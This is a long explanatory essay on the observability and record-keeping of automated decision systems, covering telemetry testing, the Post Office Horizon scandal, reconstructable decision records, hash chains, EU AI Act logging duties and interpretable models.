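A program can pass its tests without being observable. If it passes a test suite that never examines its telemetry, it will still pass after someone deletes every instruction whose only effect is to emit telemetry, because its outputs will be the same. But nobody will then be able to tell what happens inside it, except where the outputs reveal it.

Suppose, for example, that the tests for the two-part award check only the total, and the engine writes the housing part to a log. Deleting the log reduces the rank from 2 to 1 but changes no test results.

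The argument doesn't work for every program. If the award letter already sets out both parts, deleting the log removes little information. Deleting it could also change the outputs if a fault depends on timing. But one program that passes its tests and is not observable is enough to show that passing tests does not guarantee observability.

Google's practice suggests that test suites often ignore telemetry. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as deleting a block of code, and reports changes that no test detects. Google's developers initially judged 85% of these reports not worth acting on. Engineers therefore set the tool to skip some kinds of code, including log statements, which they say unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program) typically don't cover. *Does mutation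 testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes the same rule. The tool could delete log statements from real code to check whether any test fails, but Google chose not to use it this way because developers saw little value in testing them. This is a judgement about software in general, and a bank might well test its audit log.

An experiment by Tao and colleagues shows that software can work without being observable. They had three AI models each write 200 systems made up of small services, checked that the systems were running, and then caused faults of 13 kinds, such as a failed database or a wrong clock. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the faults left explicit evidence in the logs, or 7% to 21% if systems that never ran are excluded. Many systems wrote plenty of logs, but about ordinary events. A wrong clock could make a benefit system pay last year's rates, yet across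 the three models the logs gave evidence of this fault only about 1% of the time.

The experiment confirmed that a system was running, which is a much weaker check than a test suite. Tao and colleagues also looked only at logs, and searched them for evidence they had specified in advance, so they may have missed some signs of trouble. In another part of the study, they removed the telemetry code from existing software and asked the models to restore it. When they explicitly asked for better observability, one model wrote more than twice as many telemetry statements, but the share of the content that matched what human engineers had recorded fell from 33% to 20%.

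### Testing the telemetry

Engineers should test the telemetry too, but such tests cover only faults that someone thought of. For example, engineers can disconnect the disability register on purpose and check that the log records the missing answer. A copy of the program without telemetry would fail this test. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses deliberate faults in this way for AI agents, and includes runs without a fault to measure false alarms. But if engineers deleted all the telemetry except what these tests check, the program would still pass, and the office would have no way to investigate a fault that nobody imagined.

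A better version of the reply does not depend on guessing the faults. A tester could take random claims, give a colleague only the telemetry, and ask her to work out the housing part, the supplement and every other internal value. This resembles the rank condition, which covers every possible state at once. If she succeeded on a large sample, the office would have good evidence that the system is observable with respect to those values. But the tester must first list what makes up the state, and can leave something out.

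For a system that makes decisions about people, that list includes more than the program's own variables. It includes the versions of the rules and the model, and the data as they stood at the time, since a claimant's rent may have changed by the time anyone looks. It also includes intermediate values, such as the two parts of the award or the number of months since the claimant last moved. Manual edits belong on it, with who made them and when, because an official who types in a new income changes the award without any change to the code.

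Downstream effects are the easiest to forget. The £120 award goes to a payments system and perhaps later to a debt team. If the office corrects the figure only in the rules engine, the wrong figure remains everywhere else it was sent.

### Observable to whom

In Kalman's terms, each observer of a system has a different *C*. A supplier that receives the total and the housing part has a *C* of rank 2, while a claimant who sees only the payment on her bank statement has one of rank 1. Observers also need to know how the system works. Only people who know about the 10% rise in April can use it to work out the split.

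Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe the same problem in large cloud systems and call it differential observability. Automatic failure detectors may find nothing wrong with a component while the programs that depend on it are having problems. They argue that these subtle faults, more than outright crashes, tend to cause the major breakdowns. Li and Huang (2024), in a later talk also called *Gray Failure*, made the same case about Microsoft's cloud, so the tools developed in the intervening seven years had evidently not solved the problem. By the same reasoning, a failure that is silent to the office may be obvious to the claimants who lost £25, even while every measurement on the office's screens looks normal.

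A system can be observable to its supplier but to nearly no one else. Horizon was far more observable to its supplier than to the branch managers whom the Post Office held liable for its shortfalls. Sometimes the restriction is deliberate, as when DWP hides its risk rating from the officials who decide on advances. When a supplier describes its system as observable, the buyer should ask who can observe it and which parts of the system's state they can recover. Access should have limits, because letting everyone see everything would expose claimants' private lives and might help fraudsters avoid referral, but a claimant can see how the office calculated her own award without seeing anyone else's.

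Observability can reveal design faults that nobody has noticed, though it does not fix them. If the benefit office can see that 20 claims a week go ahead without an answer from the disability register, it can change the engine to stop and refer those claims to an official. Otherwise, it has no reason to change anything. Observability helps less when the fault is already known. HMRC already knew that its travel records were weak evidence, and more telemetry would not have made them stronger.

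## The Post Office's Horizon system

Between 2000 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, because its accounting system, Horizon, reported that money was missing. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, had records of faults that could make money falsely appear to be missing, but the defendants did not have those records. The fullest technical account is *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). Fraser, a High Court judge, wrote it after 555 subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, sued the Post Office. He ruled on how the system had behaved since 2000 and left individual claimants' losses to later trials.

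### How a shortfall appeared

Subpostmasters kept their accounts on paper until the Post Office began installing Horizon in late 1999. Horizon worked as a till, kept the branch's accounts and passed on transactions for outside clients, such as banks and the lottery. The original version, now called Legacy Horizon, stored its data in the branches. Horizon Online replaced it in 2010 and stored the data centrally. A further version, HNG-A, followed in 2017.

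Every four or five weeks, Horizon worked out how much cash a branch should have:

expected cash = opening cash + cash in − cash out

The subpostmaster then counted the cash and typed in the total. Suppose a branch opens with £10,000, takes in £50,000 and pays out £45,000, so it should hold £15,000. If Horizon records a £2,000 cash delivery twice, it will expect £17,000 and report a £2,000 shortfall, even though no cash is missing.

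A mismatch of this kind means that the count is wrong, the calculation is wrong or cash is missing, but it doesn't show which. The Post Office usually trusted the calculation. Subpostmasters had to pay in any shortfall under £150. If it was larger, they could either pay it in or ask for time to pay. They could not open the branch for the next period until they had done one of these. They could complain to a telephone helpline, but they could not record a dispute on Horizon. The system's chief architect told the court that its designers had deliberately left out a dispute button. A subpostmaster's acceptance of the accounts was therefore poor evidence that they agreed with them.

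### Controls that kept the record intact

The Post Office argued that Horizon's controls made it extremely unlikely that the system was to blame for shortfalls. One control required every customer's basket of transactions to net to zero. In 2012, for example, a customer at the Lepton branch paid a £76.09 phone bill by withdrawing £80 from a bank account, and received £3.91 in change:

£80.00 − £76.09 − £3.91 = £0

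Horizon was supposed to store all of a balanced basket or none of it. This is a form of double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) quotes the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, as saying that double entry works because most mistakes affect only one column of figures, so the totals stop matching and the bookkeeper can find them quickly. But if a fault puts matching errors in both columns, the totals still agree.

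Other controls protected the data after Horizon had stored it. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, explained in *Witness Statement of Gareth Idris Jenkins* that every record had its own sequence number, so a gap in the numbers would show that a record was missing. His *Report on Horizon Data Integrity* describes how the data centre sealed its copy with a checksum, a number calculated from the data and kept separately. If anyone altered the data, repeating the calculation would give a different number. Horizon Online also used digital signatures, which let a reader check where a message came from and whether anyone had changed it since.

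The sealed copy went into an audit store, where software could write each item only once but Fujitsu staff could read it repeatedly. The store included keystrokes from the branch.

These controls are useful, but they mostly show that a record is complete and unaltered. They don't show that it is correct. If Horizon records a delivery twice, both entries can balance, carry valid sequence numbers and remain unaltered in the audit store.

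### Three bugs

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, dated between 1999 and 2018. At least five of them did not affect branch accounts. Several others produced records that were intact but wrong.

In October 2015 the subpostmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 to a part-time outreach branch. An automatic log-out had earlier failed to close a process properly, so the delivery screen stayed up and its Enter button still worked. The subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, and Horizon recorded £32,000. Fujitsu searched for other cash pouches that Horizon had recorded more than once and found 112 possible cases going back to February 2010.

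The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of these at the time, and Fraser found no evidence that anyone paid for this bug in the end. But for more than five years, people had corrected the amounts without realising that the software was at fault. The Post Office's barrister pointed out that an outsider could not distinguish the bug from a person accidentally entering the same delivery twice. He was defending Horizon, but his point helps to explain how a subpostmaster could get the blame.

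The second bug put a wrong figure into the audit record itself. A suspense account holds discrepancies that a branch has not yet settled. In late 2010 Horizon failed to delete some old suspense records, and it added the old amounts to the new accounts when the same accounting period came round in each of the next two years. The bug affected 14 branches, one of which had a false loss of £9,799.88 and another a false gain of £3,100. Horizon gave subpostmasters the wrong amount to clear, and the audit record accurately showed that amount. Jenkins wrote, correctly, that the audit trail was not corrupt. A reader could have found the error by recalculating the balance from the transactions, but only after someone doubted the figure.

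In the third case, Horizon's control against duplicates did not work. Each pouch of cash had a barcode, and Horizon was meant to reject any pouch it had already accepted. A programmer had used the wrong name for the pouch's identifier, so the check never found an earlier delivery. In 2010 two counters in one branch accepted the same pouch, containing £410 in coins, within about a minute. A test that delivered each pouch only once would not have revealed the error.

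Fraser concluded that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of the first online version was questionable. The experts on both sides agreed that HNG-A was relatively robust. The Post Office's internal *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) described the finding about HNG-A as the one positive and said the Post Office had otherwise lost on virtually every point.

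### Who could see what

Observability depends on the observer, and in Horizon's case the differences were large.

| | Fujitsu | Post Office | Subpostmaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch transactions | All | Copies in its own management systems | Their own, for 42 days and later 60 |
| Keys pressed at the counter | In the audit store | On request to Fujitsu | No direct access |
| Known faults and incident tickets | Yes | What Fujitsu passed on | No |
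| Fujitsu's changes to branch data | Yes, but poorly logged | What Fujitsu passed on | Could look like their own entries |

Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log of faults and how to deal with them, and opened a ticket for each incident they investigated. One fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop data from copying properly between a branch's terminals and cause a cash transfer to be entered twice. In February 2006 a Fujitsu engineer, Anne Chambers, wrote that it had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks. According to Fraser, its effects lasted from 2000 to 2010, and nobody had told the subpostmasters about it.

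The tickets were not always reliable either. Fujitsu closed some as user error even though they recorded that a visiting engineer or a Post Office auditor had seen the problem happen and ruled out a mistake by the user. Counting the tickets by closing code would therefore have underestimated the number of software faults. Fujitsu did not disclose 5,000 entries from the Known Error Log until September 2019, months after the trial had ended.

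One bug could make a discrepancy disappear from a branch's screen but remain in the central accounts. This could happen if a subpostmaster cancelled the end-of-period process and then continued in the same session. The bug affected about 60 branches in 2010. Fujitsu's monitoring could detect the mismatch, but the branch got no explicit message about it.

The parties asked Fraser whether Horizon alerted subpostmasters to its bugs, and he answered that it did not. The experts agreed that no system can detect all its own faults, though Horizon had automatic checks that could detect some. Subpostmasters could print their transaction logs, but only on till rolls. A Post Office witness compared the length of the roll for one busy day to the size of the courtroom.

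Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions remotely, without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. An inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. Fujitsu did not acknowledge the extent of these powers until shortly before the trial. It had no logs of what its most privileged users did before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. Staff used one powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, or about once every working day, but the experts could not establish what they did each time.

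### Audit data that nobody requested

The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for audit data, but the experts agreed that it did not consult the full data before deciding how to handle discrepancies. It relied on its own management systems, one of which, Credence, did not record every key a subpostmaster pressed.

At the Lepton branch, Credence data indicated that the subpostmaster had reversed a £76.09 phone bill payment, so the Post Office told him to make up the money. He paid, but denied reversing anything and brought in a forensic accountant. Jenkins then checked the audit data and found that the subpostmaster was right. Fraser observed that if the subpostmaster had paid without disputing it, the Post Office would have kept money it wasn't owed.

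The Post Office said that using audit data for every correction would be disproportionate. Fraser accepted this for routine corrections, but not for disputes, and certainly not for criminal cases. The Post Office had issued more than 100,000 routine corrections a year since 2006. Fujitsu's contract price covered some requests for audit data each year, and Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each extra one. If each request cost £300, checking 100,000 corrections would cost £30 million a year, while checking 900 prosecutions would cost £270,000 in total. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

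The corrections were sometimes wrong. The Post Office kept no comprehensive record of how many challenges to them succeeded, but it had wrongly issued 23% of the disputed corrections relating to one bank, Santander.

Fraser called the audit data a complete and accurate record and the best evidence available. That may be slightly too generous, because he also cited gaps and duplicates in the audit store as examples of failed controls. The audit data was much better evidence than Credence, but a court would still need to know which faults and remote changes could have affected it.

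### The presumption that the computer was right

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly, and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000. Since then, the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly has applied.

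Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* says that the Post Office supported the repeal when the Law Commission consulted on it. The article also cites the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Law Commission wrongly assumed most computer errors are either obvious to operators or caused by them. The suspense account bug was neither obvious to operators nor caused by them.

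A defendant needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and a subpostmaster who could say only that the money should have been there had little. The Known Error Log or the incident tickets might have helped, but Fujitsu held them. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office prosecuted people without disclosing bugs it knew about.

Sources disagree about how much the rule itself mattered. The same article says that prosecutors used it successfully, while Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) says that apparently nobody invoked it in the Horizon cases, but that it affected them anyway. A presumption helps prosecutors even if they never mention it, because they do not have to prove the point. Section 69 might not have saved every defendant, either. Prosecutors could have called a Fujitsu witness to describe the sequence numbers and double-entry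 checks, and a court might have found that convincing.

The presumption also makes it easy to confuse the probability that Horizon will create a false shortfall with the probability that a given shortfall is false. Suppose that 12,000 branches each balance their accounts 12 times a year, and that Horizon creates a false shortfall in one balance in 1,000, or 144 a year. If theft causes another 144, then half of all shortfalls are false, even though 99.9% of balances contain no false shortfall. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to suffer a loss from a Horizon bug. But a criminal court has to ask what caused a shortfall that has already appeared, and Fraser found a material risk that Horizon was the cause in both versions used before 2017.

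### Convictions and reform

Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 prosecutions. After Fraser's judgment, appeal courts began to overturn convictions individually. Parliament then took the unprecedented step of quashing the rest together through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024.

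Some cases are still unresolved. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), supported by the Post Office, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of those prosecutions were behind schedule.

The government has been slower to change the rule of evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption. The ministry's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* asks which kinds of evidence a new rule should cover, since a text message differs from a figure calculated by software. It also warns that making prosecutors prove that every device worked correctly could delay trials, which is a reasonable concern because a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. In July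 2025 the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on the scandal's human impact. Solicitors Journal later still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform. It cited reports from that August of a cover-up at the courts service, where a software bug had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

In the United States, a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert witness, if that kind of output would normally need one. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal went back for revision in June 2026. Even as drafted, it might not have covered Horizon, because it is mainly aimed at output that resembles an expert's opinion, such as a probability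 that two voices match. A branch balance is mostly addition and subtraction, and prosecutors could have offered it as an ordinary business record.

### What better observability could have changed

The Ministry of Justice attributes the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

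There is good evidence that the Post Office sometimes chose not to investigate problems with Horizon, and more telemetry would not have made it more willing to. In July 2016 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about the Dalmellington bug. A colleague ordered an urgent review and called it off the same day. The Post Office redacted the reason from the emails it gave the court. *The Post Office IT scandal* (2022), an article in a law journal, argues that management controls and corporate culture affect both how many bugs a company creates and how it responds to them.

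Better observability would have helped Fujitsu less than one might expect, because its data was good enough to reveal two Horizon bugs before anyone thought to look for them. When a branch reported the suspense account bug to Fujitsu in February 2013, Fujitsu's engineers found the cause within three days. Two branches had complained to the Post Office a year earlier, but the Post Office wrote off the amounts without asking Fujitsu to investigate. The data that revealed the Dalmellington bug had existed since 2010, and a routine search for duplicate pouches could have found the bug then.

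The Post Office would have gained more, because it relied on Fujitsu to diagnose faults and had to request the audit data. With direct access, its investigators could have checked a disputed transaction themselves before accusing anyone, if they had chosen to.

Subpostmasters had the most to gain from seeing their own audit data and a list of known faults. They could have challenged a shortfall before paying it, and defendants would have had evidence to rebut the presumption. But as Fraser accepted, some subpostmasters would not have understood the raw data, and each saw only a small part of the system. They would have needed expert help and information about other branches to recognise a pattern.

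The government's explanation is therefore compatible with the argument for observability. The Post Office and Fujitsu were able to withhold evidence because the defendants had no copies. If each branch had automatically received its audit data, concealing a duplicated delivery would have been much harder. But the audit data would not have shown subpostmasters what Fujitsu's privileged users had done to the accounts, because Fujitsu did not record those actions for most of the period.

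## Records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A decision record is the stored information that lets someone reconstruct and check a particular decision. In the dispute over the phone bill payment at Lepton, the Post Office had data about the transaction from the start, but not enough to work out what had happened.

A decision record differs from telemetry, which engineers use to keep a system working. Engineers can keep only a sample of telemetry, leave out personal details and delete it after a few weeks. An institution needs a record of every decision, because nobody knows in advance who will appeal. Each record has to include the personal details that determined the result and last as long as someone could dispute the decision.

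An access log lists who opened or changed a file and when. It helps an institution catch staff who look up their neighbours' files, but it doesn't show how a decision was reached.

A hypothetical housing-benefit office leaves out a claimant's supplement because the disability register did not respond to a query. The telemetry might show that the query timed out at 02:14. The access log would have no entry, because no official opened the claim. The decision record would show a housing part of £120, a supplement of £0 and the reason for the zero, "no answer from register", which an official could not mistake for "not disabled".

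### The reconstruction test

A decision record is good enough if someone outside the team that runs the system, such as an auditor or a claimant's adviser, can use it to rerun the case and either get the same output or explain exactly why the output differs. Team members are less suitable for this test because they may fill gaps in the record from memory without noticing.

The rerun should be done on a machine with no connection to the live databases. Otherwise the program may look up a missing fact in today's data, and the output may match only because that fact hasn't changed. On an isolated machine, the program stops when it needs something that the record lacks, which shows the tester what is missing. The record therefore has to include the original replies from outside services, since a query to the disability register that failed in March may succeed now.

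Some reruns will give a different output from the original for a good reason. If the office refers a few low-risk claims to investigators at random, as a control, the rerun will pick different claims unless the record includes the random number the program drew. A language model's answers also vary between runs, so the record should include the original answer. If an official overruled the program, the record should give the official's name and reason.

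The office can run this test on a random sample. If an outsider reproduces 300 decisions out of 300, the 95% upper bound on the share of records that would fail is 1%, by the same arithmetic as for test cases. The exercise also shows whether staff can find the records at all. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but they often can't prove that the policies cover a specific AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. (The IAPP is a professional association for privacy specialists.)

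A program with the wrong savings limit will produce the same wrong award twice, so a matching output doesn't show that the decision was right. But an outsider can see which limit the program used and compare it with the law.

### What the record contains

Suppose a claimant pays rent of £150 a week. The office's rules reduce her housing part by 60p for every £1 of weekly income above £100, and she also gets the £25 supplement. On Monday 16 March 2026 the office paid her £145.

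| Contents | Question answered | Entry for this award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs as they stood at the time, and their sources | What did the system know? | Rent £150, from tenancy agreement; income £150, from form received 3 November 2025; disability, from register |
| Version of the rules or model | Which rules did it apply? | Rules 7.2; risk model 3.1 |
| Intermediate values | How did it get from the inputs to the output? | Housing part £120; supplement £25 |
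| Output and any threshold | What was the result, and how close was it to a different one? | Award £145; risk score 0.40, referral threshold 0.70 |
| People who saw or changed it | Did anyone take part? | Nobody before payment |
| Action taken | What happened to the claimant? | £145 sent to the payments system |
| Later corrections | Has anyone put it right? | 10 April, official 14: income £200 from 2 March, form received 11 March |

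Inputs are easy to lose because many databases keep only the latest value. When an official enters a new income, the old one is overwritten, and an award that depended on it can no longer be explained. The office also has to keep each old version of the program, with its settings, in a form that still runs, because a version number is useless by itself.

### A late income update

The claimant's working hours went up on 2 March, which raised her income from £150 to £200 a week. From then on her award should have been:

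£150 − 0.6 × (£200 − £100) + £25 = £115

The office paid her £145 on each of the six Mondays from 2 March to 6 April, before an official entered the new income on 10 April. It overpaid her by £30 each time, or £180 in total.

Suppose the rules let an office recover an overpayment caused by a claimant's late report, but not one caused by the office's own delay. In October its debt team demands that a claimant repay £180. The team's screen shows that her income changed on 10 April, and the team assumes she reported the change that day. She says she told the office in March.

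The claimant's adviser first reruns the award of 16 March from the record. With an income of £150, the program again produces £145, so it worked correctly on the information it had. She then reads the correction, which shows that the higher income began on 2 March, the office received the form on 11 March and the official entered it on 10 April. The debt team had seen only the last of these dates.

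The payments on 2 and 9 March came before the claimant's report, so she owes £60. The other four came after it, so the remaining £120 was the office's mistake. If the database had overwritten the old income, a rerun would have produced £115, and nobody could have explained why the office had paid £145.

### Protecting records from alteration

The adviser's argument depends on the date of 11 March, which someone at the office could have changed once the dispute began. One protection is a hash chain. A hash function produces a kind of checksum called a fingerprint, often 64 characters long, and a good one makes it impractical to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a chain, the office calculates each record's fingerprint from the record together with the fingerprint before it:

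*h*(*n*) = *H*(record *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(*n*) is the fingerprint of record *n*. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who recalculates the chain can see where it stops matching.

But a person who controls the whole chain can alter record 500 and recalculate everything after it, which takes a computer about a second for a week's 20,000 decisions. The office therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, every night. If someone later changes that day's records, the chain will no longer match the auditor's copy. This check can't detect changes made before the fingerprint was sent.

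Write-once storage, which Horizon's audit store used, prevents a record from being overwritten until a set date. Separate custody means giving a copy to people who don't run the system or defend its decisions. For a single award, the claimant is a good custodian. If the office had emailed her a dated receipt for her form, she could have proved when she sent it without relying on the office's records.

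Like Horizon's controls, these protections don't show that a record was right when the system wrote it. A hash chain also can't reveal a decision that the system never recorded. The office can look for such gaps by counting. If it made 20,000 payments in a week and has 19,988 records, 12 are missing.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include standalone software, such as programs that sort job applications or score people for credit, and parts of products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as one reason for the law that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which can make it hard to tell whether the system has unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a public benefit.

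The logging duties only partly solve that problem. The main one, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider (the organisation that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor the system.

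Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the results. This is close to a decision record, but only for matches. Article 12 has no such list for benefits, hiring or credit, so a provider could arguably comply with logs that don't allow anyone to reconstruct a decision. The Act separately gives some people a right to an explanation, which an institution will struggle to honour accurately without a record of how the decision was made.

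The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 places a similar duty on providers, and Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, a law firm's summary, gives the same six-month minimum. Each party has to keep only the logs under its own control, so a deployer may keep everything it has and still lack records it needs. Fujitsu's control of Horizon's audit data shows how much this can matter. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

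Six months would be too short for the claimant above, who received the debt team's demand seven months after the award of 16 March. An "appropriate" period for benefit decisions should therefore be longer than the minimum. Other laws can also change the period. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, an engineering guide, advises keeping logs for the longer period if another law sets a different one. This is sensible when the other law requires longer retention, but Article 26 specifically mentions data protection law, which may require earlier deletion.

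If the housing-benefit office were in the EU, the Act might also not cover its more important program, the rules engine that determines what every claimant gets. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. The office's risk model would probably qualify, but the rules engine might not, because it only applies rules that people wrote.

### The new timetable

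The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The logging duties are unchanged, but they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause, since other parts of the Act kept their dates.

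If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The same exemption covers further copies of the same model. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and whose design never changed significantly might therefore never have to meet the logging rules. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefit office could wait almost three years past the relevant date.

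### Standards for logs

Because Article 12 is general, much of the detail will come from technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they prove otherwise. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including logging.

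The logging standards were unfinished in mid-2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, supplies the technical specification, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that builds on it, connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). In June, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. A data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal still listed both as under development in July (Portail Qualité, 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization*).

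*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reports that the first standard to support the EU AI Act covers providers' quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard became applicable in October 2026, after the Commission listed it.

CEN plans to publish *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027, six months before the first deadline, and the Commission must still review it after that. The process may go faster than usual under a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measure lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well, but the comments then have to wait for the next version.

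The European draft interprets traceability as the ability to reconstruct from logs how the system was functioning, well enough for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less than reconstructing a decision. The housing-benefit program would have met the requirement on 16 March, but the claimant would still have had no answer about her £180.

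In other respects the draft is stricter than the Act. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, logs must last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft's definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not happen, which would cover the disability register's missing reply.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the 2025 draft of the international standard, lists events to log, such as software errors, unusual inputs, drift and human intervention. It acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, which is a good reason to store everything each decision was based on from the first day.

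### Privacy, security and cost

Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A million detailed records a year will also attract thieves and curious staff. According to the draft international standard, logging also adds complexity and cost, and can slow a system down. Storage costs the housing-benefit office little, but keeping old versions of the program working is likely to cost much more.

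The office needs to keep a record of every decision, because any claimant may need hers. But it can keep a small sample of detailed traces rather than all of them.

Pseudonymisation replaces a person's name with a reference and stores the key linking the two elsewhere. An engineer can then investigate a fault without learning whose award it was. This protection is incomplete, because a rare disability and an exact rent may identify someone in a small town. Blurring the figures would protect people better, but rerunning the calculation would no longer reproduce the original award. If the office rounded an income of £170 to £150, for example, the recalculated award would be £12 too high.

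Retention limits let the office delete personal details once the time for appeals and debt recovery has passed, provided it suspends deletion for any case in dispute. The office can delete a record without breaking the hash chain if it keeps the record's fingerprint. Someone might still work out the contents by trying likely incomes until one matched the fingerprint. To prevent this, the office can add a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint, and delete the number with the record. Write-once storage needs an expiry date that matches the retention period.

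Any limit on how long records are kept disadvantages claimants who don't know their awards were wrong. If the office deletes records after two years and then discovers that it has misapplied a rule for five, it can't use them to find the people it underpaid in the first three.

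## Explaining how a model reached its output

A complete decision record lets an auditor rerun a housing-benefit claim and get the same risk score. But if the model averages the results of 500 decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions), the auditor may still not know why the score is high. Explainability also requires that someone can give a true and usable account of why the model produced that score.

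Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions of an explanation, all of which describe it as something that helps its audience understand. They argue that the definition should also require the information to be provably correct. Requiring proof is too strict for most statistical models, but a false account shouldn't count as an explanation even if it satisfies its audience. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, point out that a requirement to explain has to state who needs the explanation, in what form and detail, and how to verify it.

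### Records, disclosure and justification

Observability lets people work out what happened inside a system. Transparency concerns what the institution discloses. An office that published all 500 trees in its model would be transparent but would have explained nothing. Justification concerns whether it was right to act on the output. An investigator may learn that a claim scored high because the claimant had just moved house, and still think this is a poor reason to go through her bank statements.

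A decision can be fully recorded and still be unexplained. Suppose a model made up of decision trees scores a claim 60 out of 100, and an outsider reproduces that score exactly from the decision record, including each tree's output. Nobody at the office can tell the claimant why she didn't score 20.

A decision can also be explained correctly and later be impossible to check. For example, an official tells a claimant at the counter that she will get nothing because her savings of £16,400 exceed the £16,000 limit. The explanation is true and complete, but a month later someone overwrites the savings figure, and when she appeals, nobody can check what was on file.

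### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the whole of them. Researchers call these models interpretable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example built from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
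- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Nobody wrote these rules by hand. A program called CORELS searched for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

Here *λ* is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

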